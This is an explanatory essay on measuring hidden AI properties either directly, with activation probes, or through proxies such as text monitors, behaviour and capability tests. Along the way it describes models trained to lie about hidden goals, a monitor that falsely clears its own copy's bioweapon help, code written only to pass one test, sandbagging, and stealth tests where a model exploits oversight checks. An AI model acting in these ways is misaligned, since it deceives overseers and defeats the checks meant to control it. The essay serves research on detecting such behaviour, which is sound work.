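# Measuring an Unwanted AI Property Directly or Through Something Correlated With It

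## Targets, detectors and proxies

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and its developers cannot look up what it will do or why. Some of its properties show in ordinary use, such as whether it writes working code. Others might stay hidden. A model could pursue a goal that its developers never intended, or assert something that it takes to be false, while its answers still look normal. To find out, researchers can try to detect the property itself, or they can measure something that tends to occur with it, such as suspicious wording or signs of planning. Similarly, a doctor can look for a virus in a patient's blood or take the patient's temperature.

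A model from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, illustrates this choice. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained it to invent plausible academic citations when answering questions about AI safety, and to deny this when asked. If a user asks and the model says no, an overseer learns what the model asserts. But an honest model would say the same, so the overseer cannot tell the two apart from the answer alone.

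The overseer can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Here that evidence would be nearly conclusive. Cooney and colleagues trained a companion model to believe that the user is female, and it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then denies it. But the overseer is still measuring text that the model wrote. Cooney and colleagues warn that this reasoning may not faithfully reflect the underlying computation, because they included such reasoning in the training material.

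Or the overseer can run a probe, which is a small classifier, on the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text). Researchers train a probe by recording activations on many statements labelled as lies or as honest, and fitting a formula that separates the two groups. In the simplest case, the formula is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word). The probe's score on the denial measures how closely the model's activations resemble those from the lies in the training set, so it measures the goal at most indirectly.

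Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested a probe on this problem. They used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it and is therefore lying. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a reader can't tell the lies from the honest denials. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This result is impressive, but it leaves open whether the probe detected the lie or some other difference between the two models, which were trained differently.

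### Degrees of directness

The *target* is the property of the model that the overseer wants to know about, such as having a hidden goal. A *correlate* is a different property that tends to occur with the target. A *direct detector* is a procedure designed to respond to the target itself. A *proxy* is a measurement of a correlate, used to infer the target. The *validity* of any detector is the correlation between its readings and the target.

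The term "validity" comes from mental testing, where a validity study compares a test, say of intelligence, with a criterion that serves as the gold standard (Piaget-Rossel and Rousson, 2024, *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction*). Nobody has a gold standard for the goals of an ordinary language model, so researchers check detectors against *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unwanted property. The citation-inventing model is one of these. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 more in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. They trained the behaviours in, using example conversations or fictional documents that described them. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further on conversations from which another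 model had edited out the confessions.

Whether a measurement counts as direct depends on the target. A mercury barometer measures air pressure fairly directly but is only a proxy for storms. Even when it measures pressure, the air has to push on the mercury, the mercury has to move in its tube, and someone has to read the scale. Something other than the pressure can affect the result at each step. Every detector relies on a chain like this. A measurement is more direct when fewer causal steps lie between the target and the reading, and when each step is less open to other influences.

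When the target is the goal, the probe gives the right reading only if several conditions hold. The model has to have the goal, represent that it has it, and have that representation active in the conversation where it denies the goal. The conflict between the representation and the denial then has to leave a trace in the activations that the probe reads. Any of these conditions can fail. Cooney and colleagues think it likely that one could train a model that was not aware enough of its misaligned goal to report it, even if it was honest, and no lie detector would find that goal. If the overseer's target is the lie, fewer conditions have to hold, and the same probe is a more direct measure.

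The usual alternative to a probe is a *text monitor*, a second model that reads the first model's visible output or actions and scores how suspicious they look. Its score depends on what the first model did and wrote, and on how the monitor interprets it. Researchers call such methods black-box, and methods that use the activations white-box. These terms describe what a method has access to, not how directly it measures the property. A white-box probe could still be a proxy, for example if it responded to nervous-sounding phrasing.

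A direct measurement can still be inaccurate. A cracked barometer is a direct but poor detector of pressure, and a forecaster might do better by watching the clouds.

### Screening off

Probability theory has an exact way to express that one fact makes another irrelevant. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced it in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. B *screens off* C from A when

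P(A | B, C) = P(A | B).

The left side is the probability of A given both B and C, and the right side is the probability of A given B alone. If they are equal, learning C doesn't change the probability of A for someone who already knows B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the condition in a symmetrical form, which in these letters is P(A and C | B) = P(A | B) × P(C | B). Dividing both sides by P(C | B) gives the equation above.

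Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a garden sprinkler in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on the site Read the Sequences. The sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time. The pavement becomes slippery one minute after the sprinkler starts and stays slippery until just after it stops, so the chance of slippery pavement is 90% while the sprinkler is on. At night the sprinkler is on 10% of the time. We also assume that it is on 2% of the time during the day and that nothing else wets the pavement.

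| | Sprinkler is on | Slippery, sprinkler not checked | Slippery, given sprinkler on | Slippery, given sprinkler off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 10% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Day | 2% | 1.8% | 90% | 0% |

Slippery pavement is five times as likely at night, so the time of day helps someone who has not checked the sprinkler predict whether the pavement is slippery. Once they have checked the sprinkler, the time of day adds no information, because the values in the last two columns are the same in both rows. The state of the sprinkler screens off the time of day from the slipperiness, and the case for direct measurement starts from this relation.

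Knowing the sprinkler's state screens off the time of day, but an unreliable report of it does not. Suppose a neighbour says that the sprinkler is on, and such reports are right 90% of the time whether it is on or off. At night, the chance that it is on is then 50%, and the chance of slippery pavement is 45%. By day, after the same report, the chance of slippery pavement is about 14%, because the sprinkler is so rarely on that most such reports are mistaken. Yudkowsky concedes something similar about how much an expert's credentials should count once the listener knows the expert's argument. In principle the argument screens off the credentials, but in practice they keep some weight, partly because a better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out.

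Screening off also occurs when two things have a common cause, which is the structure behind many proxies. In an example from Reichenbach, the leading man and leading lady of a theatre troupe usually eat together. Their food is tainted 10% of the time. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill when the food is tainted and a 10% chance when it isn't. Both are ill 7.3% of the time, compared with the 2.9% expected if their illnesses were independent. Neither illness causes the other, and the state of the food screens off one from the other.

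The tainted food can instead be the target, with the illnesses as its proxies. The probability that the food was tainted is 47% if one actor is ill and about 88% if both are. Two proxies that agree are therefore much better evidence than one, but they still leave roughly one chance in eight that the target is absent.

### What a correlation means for a single case

The correlation coefficient, usually written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 0 when there is no linear relation and 1 or −1 when the relation is perfect. Its square is the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other explains, which is 25% at *r* = 0.5 and 64% at *r* = 0.8.

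These percentages make prediction sound easier than it is, because variance is in squared units. Piaget-Rossel and Rousson propose measuring how much knowing the proxy's value narrows the range of likely values. For normally distributed quantities, the range narrows by 1 − √(1 − *r*²), which is 13% at a correlation of 0.5 and 40% at 0.8. If a trait has a standard deviation of 10 points, 95% of individuals score within 19.6 points of the average. A proxy with *r* = 0.5 shrinks that margin to 17 points around the predicted score, and one with *r* = 0.8 shrinks it to about 12. Halving the margin requires a correlation of 0.87.

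A cruder task is to guess only whether an individual is above or below average. Kennaway (1998), in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction*, calculated that such guesses are right two times in three at *r* = 0.5 and four times in five at *r* = 0.8, compared with one in two by chance. There is no way to tell which guesses are wrong. Being right 95% of the time would require a correlation of about 0.99.

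Extreme proxy readings are more trustworthy than middling ones, but at modest correlations very few readings are extreme enough to rely on. Kennaway found that at *r* = 0.5, fewer than 5 individuals in 1,000 have a reading extreme enough to support a guess at 95% confidence. Even at *r* = 0.9, fewer than half do. In *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, Gardner and Neufeld also found that for people in the middle 80% of a population, prediction improves rather little as the correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

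A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 cannot support a verdict on one particular model, but it is still useful for screening many. Someone who must pick 100 models out of 10,000 for closer inspection would do far better with such a proxy than by choosing at random.

Correlations also shrink along a causal chain, so directness can be roughly quantified. If every step is linear and the disturbances at different steps are independent, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations at each step. For example, four steps with correlations of 0.9 give an end-to-end correlation of about 0.66.

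### Lies, deception and the scoring of detectors

In research on language models, a *lie* is usually a statement that the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this a knowing falsehood, and point out that such a statement can be true if the model's belief is mistaken. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define a different target, *strategic deception*, as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity in order to accomplish some outcome. A model can deceive with carefully chosen truths, and it can lie without deceptive intent, as when it gives a wrong answer because a user told it to. Smith and colleagues exclude camouflage and reflex from their definition because these can mislead without any attempt to do so, as when a stick insect's appearance misleads birds.

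Both definitions mention beliefs, which nobody can observe, so experimenters need a working rule. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical one. The model judges about 450 statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to be truthful and sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This rule is sensible for simple facts but harder to apply to models that learned their falsehoods in training. As Cooney and colleagues note, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise.

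Because a statement either is a lie or is not, researchers usually report a detector's validity as how often it is right on cases with known labels, rather than as a correlation coefficient. The *true-positive rate* is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. For the probe on the two denying models, these rates were 94% and 3%. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a case. A lower threshold flags more lies but also more honest statements. To summarise a detector without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random real case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; the same probe reached 0.995. A detector with a high AUROC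 can still perform poorly in use if its threshold is badly set, even though it ranks cases well.

### Three positions

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the deception team at FAR.AI, the organisation behind the probe experiment, argues that black-box monitoring has structural limits and favours targeting deception itself through the model's internal representations. A more modest position, which Cooney and colleagues call the "weak hope", is that a detector can be useful even if it only responds to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour, provided that overseers combine it with other tools. Their own work aims for more than this. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and so cannot check what a detector responds to. This supports a sceptical position,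 that no detector of strategic deception can yet be called direct.

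## The case for measuring the property itself

The argument for measuring the target itself starts from a general point about evidence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky made in two short essays in 2007. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on Read the Sequences, a man called Arthur hears two surprising claims about rocks, one from a famous geologist and one from a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes. With only their word to go on, Arthur gives the geologist's claim a 90% probability and the boy's 10%. He then hears David and Ernie each argue for a claim about physics. David's argument is detailed and has references, while Ernie's relies on several leaps of faith, and Arthur again assigns 90% and 10%.

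Suppose the geologist and the boy each present a full technical argument, and the two arguments are equally good. The geologist's advantage nearly disappears. If Arthur instead learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials, David keeps his advantage. So once Arthur fully knows the arguments, he has little left to learn from the credentials, though he would still want to hear the arguments if he knew only the credentials. If he can't follow the arguments, he still has to judge the speakers.

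In *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky concludes from this that one should look for evidence as close to the question as possible. In his example, the Wright brothers claim that their plane will fly. Someone judging by authority would trust the physicist Lord Kelvin over two bicycle mechanics. Someone who can follow the brothers' calculations has much less reason to care who is more eminent, particularly as Kelvin probably has no calculations of his own. Someone who watches the plane fly mostly doesn't need the calculations either. By the same reasoning, an overseer who could see that a model disbelieves its own answer would not need to consider how suspicious the answer sounds.

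### Could authority screen off argument instead?

One reader objected that Yudkowsky had assumed his conclusion. The reader wrote that swapping a few words would turn the essay into an equally plausible case for authority screening off evidence.

Yudkowsky's answer depends on what causes what. He draws the situation as a chain:

truth → argument → expert belief

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments come to believe it. The discussion under *Hug the Query* tests the direction of this causal chain by imagining an intervention. Giving a physical theory's supporters more authority would not make the theory true or its arguments stronger. The discussion describes the chain as a first-order approximation and suggests adding noise and bias as further causes of what experts believe.

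The direction of the chain matters less than this answer suggests, because the argument screens off the authority as long as it sits in the middle. Blackwell (1951) remarks in *Comparison of Experiments* that a chain of this sort is still a chain in reverse. If Z depends on X and Y only through Y, then X, given Y and Z, also depends only on Y. So the argument would still screen off the authority if both arrows pointed the other way.

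The reader would therefore be right whenever the expert's belief comes between the facts and the argument. An experienced doctor might recognise an illness at a glance and only afterwards think of reasons for the diagnosis. If those reasons depend only on her conclusion, they add nothing for someone who already knows it, so her authority screens off her argument.

A variable in the middle also doesn't screen off the other two from each other if both arrows point into it. Learning its value instead makes each of them evidence about the other. Yudkowsky's example is the sum of two dice. A six on one die is no evidence about the other, but once we know that the sum is seven, it implies that the other die shows a one. Similarly, suppose that a hidden goal and an odd instruction from the user are unrelated, but either can cause a suspicious reply. An overseer who sees such a reply and then discovers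 an odd instruction should think a hidden goal less likely.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory puts numbers on this idea. The *mutual information* between two quantities, written I(X; Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y. The usual unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose X, Y and Z form a chain, so that Y screens off Z from X. The *data-processing inequality* is then

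I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

In words, Z carries no more information about X than Y does. To prove it, we can split the information that Y and Z jointly give about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The second term on the left is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because X and Z are independent given Y. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y). They are equal only if Z keeps all the information Y contains about X.

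For example, suppose a sprinkler is on half the time. Anna looks over the fence and correctly reports whether the sprinkler is on nine times in ten. She tells Ben, who gets her message backwards one time in ten. Ben's report is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, because two mistakes cancel). Anna's report carries 0.53 bits of information about the sprinkler, and Ben's carries 0.32. Someone who has heard Anna learns nothing more about the sprinkler from Ben.

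### Blackwell's theorem

Bits measure information on average, and a detector with more bits could still be worse for a particular job. Blackwell looked for a comparison that would hold for every job. He called any measurement an experiment, and described it by the probability of each reading in each possible state of the world. One measurement is a *garbling*, or degraded copy, of another when

P(z | x) = Σ K(z | y) P(y | x), summing over all readings y.

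Here K gives the probability of turning each reading y into each reading z. K must be the same for every true state x, a requirement that *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) emphasises. Ben's report meets this requirement because he makes mistakes equally often whether the sprinkler is on or off.

The survey *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) gives the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions: Z is a garbling of Y; anyone with Y can carry out every strategy that someone with Z could; and no rational decision-maker ever does worse with Y than with Z, whatever they believed beforehand and however bad each error would be for them.

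One half of this is easy to see. Anna's listeners can achieve whatever Ben's can, because they can roll a ten-sided die, reverse her report if it lands on one, and then act as if Ben had spoken. The other half is that if Z is *not* a garbling of Y, Z is strictly better than Y for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this geometrically. The results achievable with Y form a convex set, and a plane can separate any result outside that set from it. The slope of that plane gives a decision problem in which Z is better.

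In 1951 Blackwell could prove this second half only for questions with two possible answers. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited the statisticians Sherman and Stein with the general result for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and extended it to those with infinitely many. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) covers Blackwell's theorem together with a more general data-processing inequality.

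Blackwell showed that when a question has two possible answers, such as whether a statement is a lie, detectors can be compared by their false-positive and false-negative rates alone. One lie detector dominates another if its true-positive rate is at least as high at every false-positive rate. Often neither dominates. Suppose detector A flags 60% of lies and no honest statements, and detector B flags every lie along with 40% of honest statements. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. An overseer who would shut a model down after a single flag would want A, but B would be better if a flag only led to a closer look.

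### Perfect and imperfect readings

A direct measurement makes proxies redundant if it is perfect, but not necessarily otherwise. After a measurement that never errs, the probability that the property is present is either 0 or 1, and no other evidence can change it. This holds regardless of how the proxy came about.

A direct reading that can be wrong makes a proxy redundant only if all of the proxy's information about the target comes through that reading. Ben's report meets this condition because he only repeats what Anna told him. Carla, another neighbour, looks at the sprinkler herself. Her eyesight is poor, so she is also right 82% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of Anna's. The table shows the probability that the sprinkler is on after Anna says it is.

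| | Second report is from Ben | Second report is from Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Second report agrees with Anna | 90% | 98% |
| Second report disagrees with Anna | 90% | 66% |

Ben and Carla are equally accurate, and Blackwell's theorem ranks them both below Anna. But the theorem applies to someone who has to choose one report, and people with access to several can use them all. *Transitional Conditional Independence* explains that Blackwell's condition requires only that two measurements *could* be related the way Ben's report is related to Anna's, not that they actually are.

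An expert's credentials resemble Carla's report. They still matter to some extent alongside the argument because they are also a clue to evidence that the argument leaves out.

In the comments on *Hug the Query*, one reader asked whether we should trust our eyes less if the Wright brothers were professional magicians. We should, at least a little. Seeing a plane in the air is very good evidence that it flies, but the brothers' profession would still be relevant because magicians might make a plane appear to fly when it doesn't.

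Another reader wondered whether seeing the flight makes the calculations irrelevant because it screens them off, or only because it brings the probability so close to 100%. Both are true in that example, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right. We can use the sprinkler example, because knowing that the sprinkler is on makes the time of day irrelevant but still leaves some doubt about the pavement.

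Proxies lose value as the direct reading improves. Suppose the target is present half the time, and a proxy with independent errors is right 60% of the time. After a positive result from a 90% accurate direct detector, the proxy moves the probability from 90% up to 93% or down to 86%. If the detector is 99% accurate, the proxy moves it from 99% to only 99.3% or 98.5%. Whether these shifts matter depends on the decision. An overseer who acts whenever the probability exceeds one half can ignore the proxy with either detector, but one who acts only above 92% needs it with the 90% accurate detector.

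Blackwell proved that if one measurement is a garbling of another, replacing it with the better one never makes a set of independent measurements less useful. An overseer with several independent proxies might therefore gain, and would not lose, by replacing one of them with a direct detector if the proxy is a garbling of that detector.

### What the activations contain

A language model computes its text from its activations. At each step, the final activations fix a probability for every possible next token, and a random draw picks one. Whether the model is lying can affect the draw only through those probabilities. So a complete record of the activations screens off the text from the target, and the data-processing inequality gives

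I(target; text) ≤ I(target; activations).

Each chosen token also goes back into the network as input for the next step, so the record contains nearly all of the text. Someone who completely understood a model's internals would therefore know at least as much as someone who had only read its output.

However, the inequality only compares activations and text from the same conversation. A model's text in other conversations may contain evidence that these activations lack. The inequality also covers only how much information is present, not how hard it is to extract. For example, an encrypted message can contain every detail of a plan and still be useless to someone who intercepts it but can't decrypt it.

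FAR.AI's deception team makes a similar case for white-box lie detection in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, without using the theorem. The team argues from the stronger premise that a deceptive model must represent its deception somewhere in its internal computations, whereas the inequality would hold even if the activations contained no more information about a lie than the text does. The team makes an exception for reflexes, since a model could learn to answer "No" whenever someone asks if it is misaligned. But a model that deceives only when it expects to get away with it, or that invents plausible excuses, probably needs to keep track of the truth it is hiding.

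The team worries about a model that deceives its evaluators about its aims and then does harm after deployment, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. Reliable lie detection would let developers trust their evaluations, so they could try a training method, check the result and improve it. FAR.AI also suggests a bolder use, in which developers would ask a model whether it had answered everything as a fully informed user would expect, write "yes" on its behalf, and test whether a detector registers that answer as a lie. The team says it is an open question whether detectors can work on words the model did not choose.

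Text monitors may be untrustworthy even when the text gives them enough information. FAR.AI trained a model that judges the safety of transcripts accurately, except when a copy of itself helps with bioweapons. It always declares those transcripts safe, although nothing in them states which model wrote them. Another of the team's models writes code that works only for the single test case it has seen, then argues that this is acceptable. A small monitor model, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted the code even after the researchers had told it to watch for this trick. A linear probe has no goals that a model could appeal to, and it does not need to be more capable than the model it examines.

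To support its claim about information, FAR.AI trained a model that always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions. The model convincingly denies this when a monitor interrogates it, unless the monitor supplies a password. The team takes the password as evidence that the model knows what it is hiding. This illustrates well how interrogation can fail, but it doesn't show that the evidence is missing from the model's text in general, because anyone who compared enough of its physics answers could notice the word. The team's claim is more secure for a goal that has so far affected nothing the model writes except its denials.

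### What a probe keeps

An overseer has a probe's score, not complete knowledge of the activations. The probe computes that score from the activations, just as the model computes its text from them, and both discard information. The inequality guarantees that neither the score nor the text contains more information about the target than the activations do, but it doesn't establish which of the two contains more. Showing that the score is at least as informative as the text would require showing that the probe kept enough of the information about the target.

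FAR.AI's team concedes that decoding can lose information, and that a linear probe can find only what the model represents linearly. Lying could easily be a case where this matters. Suppose a model stores its belief about a statement as +1 for true and −1 for false, and stores what it asserts in the same way. It is lying when the two numbers differ. A linear probe computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × belief + w₂ × assertion.

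The two possible lies then score w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁, and the two honest cases score w₁ + w₂ and −w₁ − w₂. Both pairs average zero, so no choice of weights and threshold puts both lies on one side and both honest cases on the other. The activations fully determine whether the model is lying, but the probe can't detect it. If the model's beliefs were mostly accurate, a text monitor that knew the facts would do better. The probe could succeed only if the network also computed the mismatch and stored it separately. Real networks may do this, but the theorem can't establish that they do.

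Researchers therefore have to test which detector is more informative. Paxton lists a related open problem, how to test whether one language model's internal representations dominate another's in Blackwell's sense, and suggests that probes might help. For lies the test is simpler in principle, because researchers can compare a probe and a text monitor at every false-positive rate on the same labelled statements. FAR.AI's team reports that even simple linear probes have performed well so far, and recommends using them alongside text monitors, partly because probes need little compute. The theory supports using both, since the probe's score and the text together contain at least as much information about the target as either does alone.

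FAR.AI also concedes that a probe can pick out the wrong representation. It may then separate the lies from the honest statements in its training examples but fail on new ones. A text monitor is usually a language model that already has broad knowledge of the world, whereas a probe starts from random values and learns only from its training examples. The team therefore accepts that text monitors may work better on unfamiliar material.

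## The case for measuring something correlated with it

The data-processing inequality is a reason to measure the activations when the target is a state of the model, such as a belief or a goal. But overseers mostly care about these states because they might lead to harm, such as sabotaged code or a false answer that someone relies on. If the target is the harm itself, the model's behaviour may be closer to it than anything in the activations.

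### Harm as the target

An invented citation misleads its reader whether or not the model believes that the paper exists. *Truthful AI* (2021) proposes standards for AI systems on this basis. An *honest* system asserts only what it believes, while a *truthful* one asserts only what is true. Third parties can test truthfulness by checking statements against the facts, without knowing what the system believes. This also closes a loophole, because a model that gains by saying something false but must not lie has an incentive to come to believe the falsehood. Even a perfect lie detector would then miss the false statement, but a fact-checker could still catch it.

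Fact-checking doesn't work when nobody knows the facts. It also fails when the statement is about the model's own goals. For example, if a model denies having a hidden goal, checking the denial requires finding out whether it has one.

People can recognise a lot of misbehaviour without a theory of what the model intended. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes current systems as misaligned in a "mundane behavioral sense": they oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. A reviewer can check for each of these by comparing the model's claims with its work.

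Even a text monitor is harder to assess when it has to judge intentions. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on LessWrong, compares two kinds of monitor. A misalignment classifier labels behaviour as intentionally misaligned, while a control monitor informs a decision, such as whether to block an action. The post argues that the classifier is harder to test against an adversary because it relies on the concept of intentional misalignment. For a control monitor, testers can count how many damaging actions get past it.

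Behaviour in a test is itself only a proxy for harm in deployment. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* traces most of the sabotage in its audits of Google's models to two causes. The models played along when they recognised a scenario as fictional, and they pursued assigned goals too hard, ignoring constraints that the instructions had left implicit. The first cause might do no damage outside a test, but the second probably would. An overseer therefore has to know why a model acted as it did in a test to predict whether it would do harm in deployment.

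The case for measuring behaviour is strongest when harms are frequent, visible and reversible, because the overseer can then observe the harms directly. It is much weaker for a disaster that has not happened yet. A model's goals affect its behaviour both in tests and later, so an overseer who knew those goals would need the tests less.

### Evidence that has to persuade

An overseer with an accurate detector may still have to convince other people before anyone withdraws the model. Ryan Greenblatt made this point in 2025, in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. He uses "legible evidence" to mean, roughly, evidence that the people who would have to act can understand and find convincing.

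Greenblatt gives an example in which researchers train an extra component of a model to report honestly what the model expects to happen. The component reports that a certain action would have very bad consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would do harm, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that they would respond strongly, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support. He has the same doubt about a deception probe that fires more when the model gets a fake opportunity to escape. He thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and that even this may not be enough.

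"At least partly" leaves room for mixed evidence. Greenblatt thinks it could be enough if researchers could read a model's reasoning, and that reasoning both looked malign and predicted what the model went on to do. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, might help people understand subtler misbehaviour. Where such methods fail, he accepts a gloomy consequence of his argument, that a misaligned model could do harm without leaving any legible evidence.

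Greenblatt still sees several uses for internals. Researchers could use them to search for an input on which the model does something plainly bad, provided they don't search so hard that any model would look misaligned. Internals could also help explain why an action is bad, or support the interpretation that a model sabotaged research because it was dangerously misaligned. Even a detector that convinces only some people is useful. The employees it convinces can tighten the precautions around a model, and a company could commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act on a certain reading. Developers could also use the detector to test ways of removing misalignment, although this works better the more robust the detector is.

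A commenter in the essay's LessWrong discussion replied that evidence can be useful to people who want correct beliefs even if it will never convince a wider public. Greenblatt agreed and pointed to the uses he had listed. The commenter's point limits how far Greenblatt's argument supports proxies. A probe is just as accurate when nobody trusts it, so a developer deciding how closely to watch its own model has no reason to prefer the more persuasive measurement over the more accurate one.

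Other commenters thought evidence from a model's internals could persuade people. One pointed out that doctors sometimes treat patients who have no outward symptoms because an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, shows a pattern that earlier cases have linked to illness. Perhaps researchers could link a probe's readings to visible misbehaviour in the same way, and people would then trust the probe alone. Greenblatt expected this to help only modestly unless it happened many times with models in real use.

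Greenblatt named a prominent opponent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Amodei has written that researchers lack solid real-world evidence of deception because they can't "catch the models red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. Greenblatt took this to mean that evidence from models' internals could win support. Another commenter thought researchers would more naturally use what they learned from the internals to produce behavioural evidence, in which case the two views hardly differ.

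Neither side had much evidence about what persuades people. A commenter who thought Greenblatt was probably right still called his case a "vibe argument" and suggested looking at how governments came to act on tobacco and ozone-depleting chemicals. The discussion did produce one anecdote, about Gemini telling a user to kill himself, a message that anyone could see was wrong. One commenter guessed that the news had changed little, but withdrew this after another reported that people in European policy cite the incident when arguing for holding AI providers accountable.

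Behaviour can also mislead people. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe how their safety team at Google DeepMind investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself. Ambiguous instructions turned out to explain its behaviour.

### Ruling the target out

Some correlates are necessary conditions for the target, so their absence rules it out. If someone can't swim, we know they didn't swim across the lake, even if we weren't watching. Evaluators who use process tracing, a method for testing causal explanations, call this kind of check a hoop test. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, while passing gives it some support without proving it.

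The same asymmetry holds for deception. If a model can deceive strategically only when it has a certain ability, then

P(deceives | lacks ability) = 0

P(deceives | has ability) = P(deceives) / P(has ability).

Suppose that 5% of models deceive and 50% have the ability to deceive. Finding that a model has the ability raises the probability that it deceives from 5% to only 10%, or to 5.6% if 90% of models have the ability. In the 50% case, the correlation between ability and deception is only 0.23, which would make ability a poor proxy by the usual standard. But a model without the ability cannot deceive. The correlation coefficient combines positive and negative results into one number, so it doesn't show that a negative result is conclusive.

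Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply this reasoning to *scheming*, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They split the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme).

The middle factor depends on the model's goals, and they consider the science too immature to support a core safety argument about those goals. But if either of the other factors is close to zero, the risk is small whatever the model's goals are. To scheme, a model must be able to recognise that someone with opposing goals can influence whether it achieves its own. It must also be able to decide to play along, evade the oversight or change the other party's goals, and then carry out that decision.

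A developer can test for such abilities with what *Safety Cases* (2024) calls proxy tasks. A red team, whose members play the adversary, lists the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. It then designs tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do. If the system still fails the tasks after the developer has trained it on them, the developer can argue that it is incapable of the harm.

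### Tests of stealth and situational awareness

Google applied this approach in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), using tests that Phuong and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. The underlying claim is that a model needs two abilities to do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. One is basic situational awareness, which means working out and using relevant details of its own deployment. The other is stealth, which means getting around oversight as well as the best humans can.

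In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible. Breaking the rules is faster, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so a model scores best by understanding the checks and exploiting them. In one test of situational awareness, the model's settings limit it to very short outputs, but its task requires longer ones. It can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing its settings.

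Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges. Google ran the tests on a similar earlier version, mostly with 50 attempts per model, and found its performance broadly similar to that of the Gemini 2.5 models. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro lacked the abilities needed to undermine human control significantly.

Outside testers examined the same model and found a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not stealthy or situationally aware enough. The tests therefore do not rule out deception itself, because a condition that is necessary for one behavior can be almost irrelevant to another. A model may need high-level stealth to cause a disaster unnoticed, but it clearly does not need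 it to try to deceive someone.

A failed test is also less conclusive if the model may be *sandbagging*, or failing on purpose. Suppose again that 5% of models deceive and half are capable of deceiving, and that incapable models always fail the test. The table shows the probability that a model is deceptive given each test result.

| | After failing | After passing |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models always pass | 0% | 10% |
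| Capable models fail 10% of the time | 0.9% | 10% |
| As above, but deceptive models fail 80% of the time | 6.8% | 2.4% |

In the last row, failing the test raises the estimated probability of deception. This reverses what the result indicates, because the property the overseer is worried about also affects the score.

Balesni and colleagues consider several ways to address sandbagging. A developer could argue that the model is incapable of it, but this would be circular if the test measured the abilities that sandbagging requires. The developer could also fine-tune the model on examples of good performance in nearly identical tasks, after which it should find it very hard to fake inability. This defence is weaker for long tasks with many steps, where the model's own choices can lead it away from the examples. Finally, the developer could monitor the model for an intention to sandbag during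 the test, but that requires a deception detector, which the overseer had hoped not to need.

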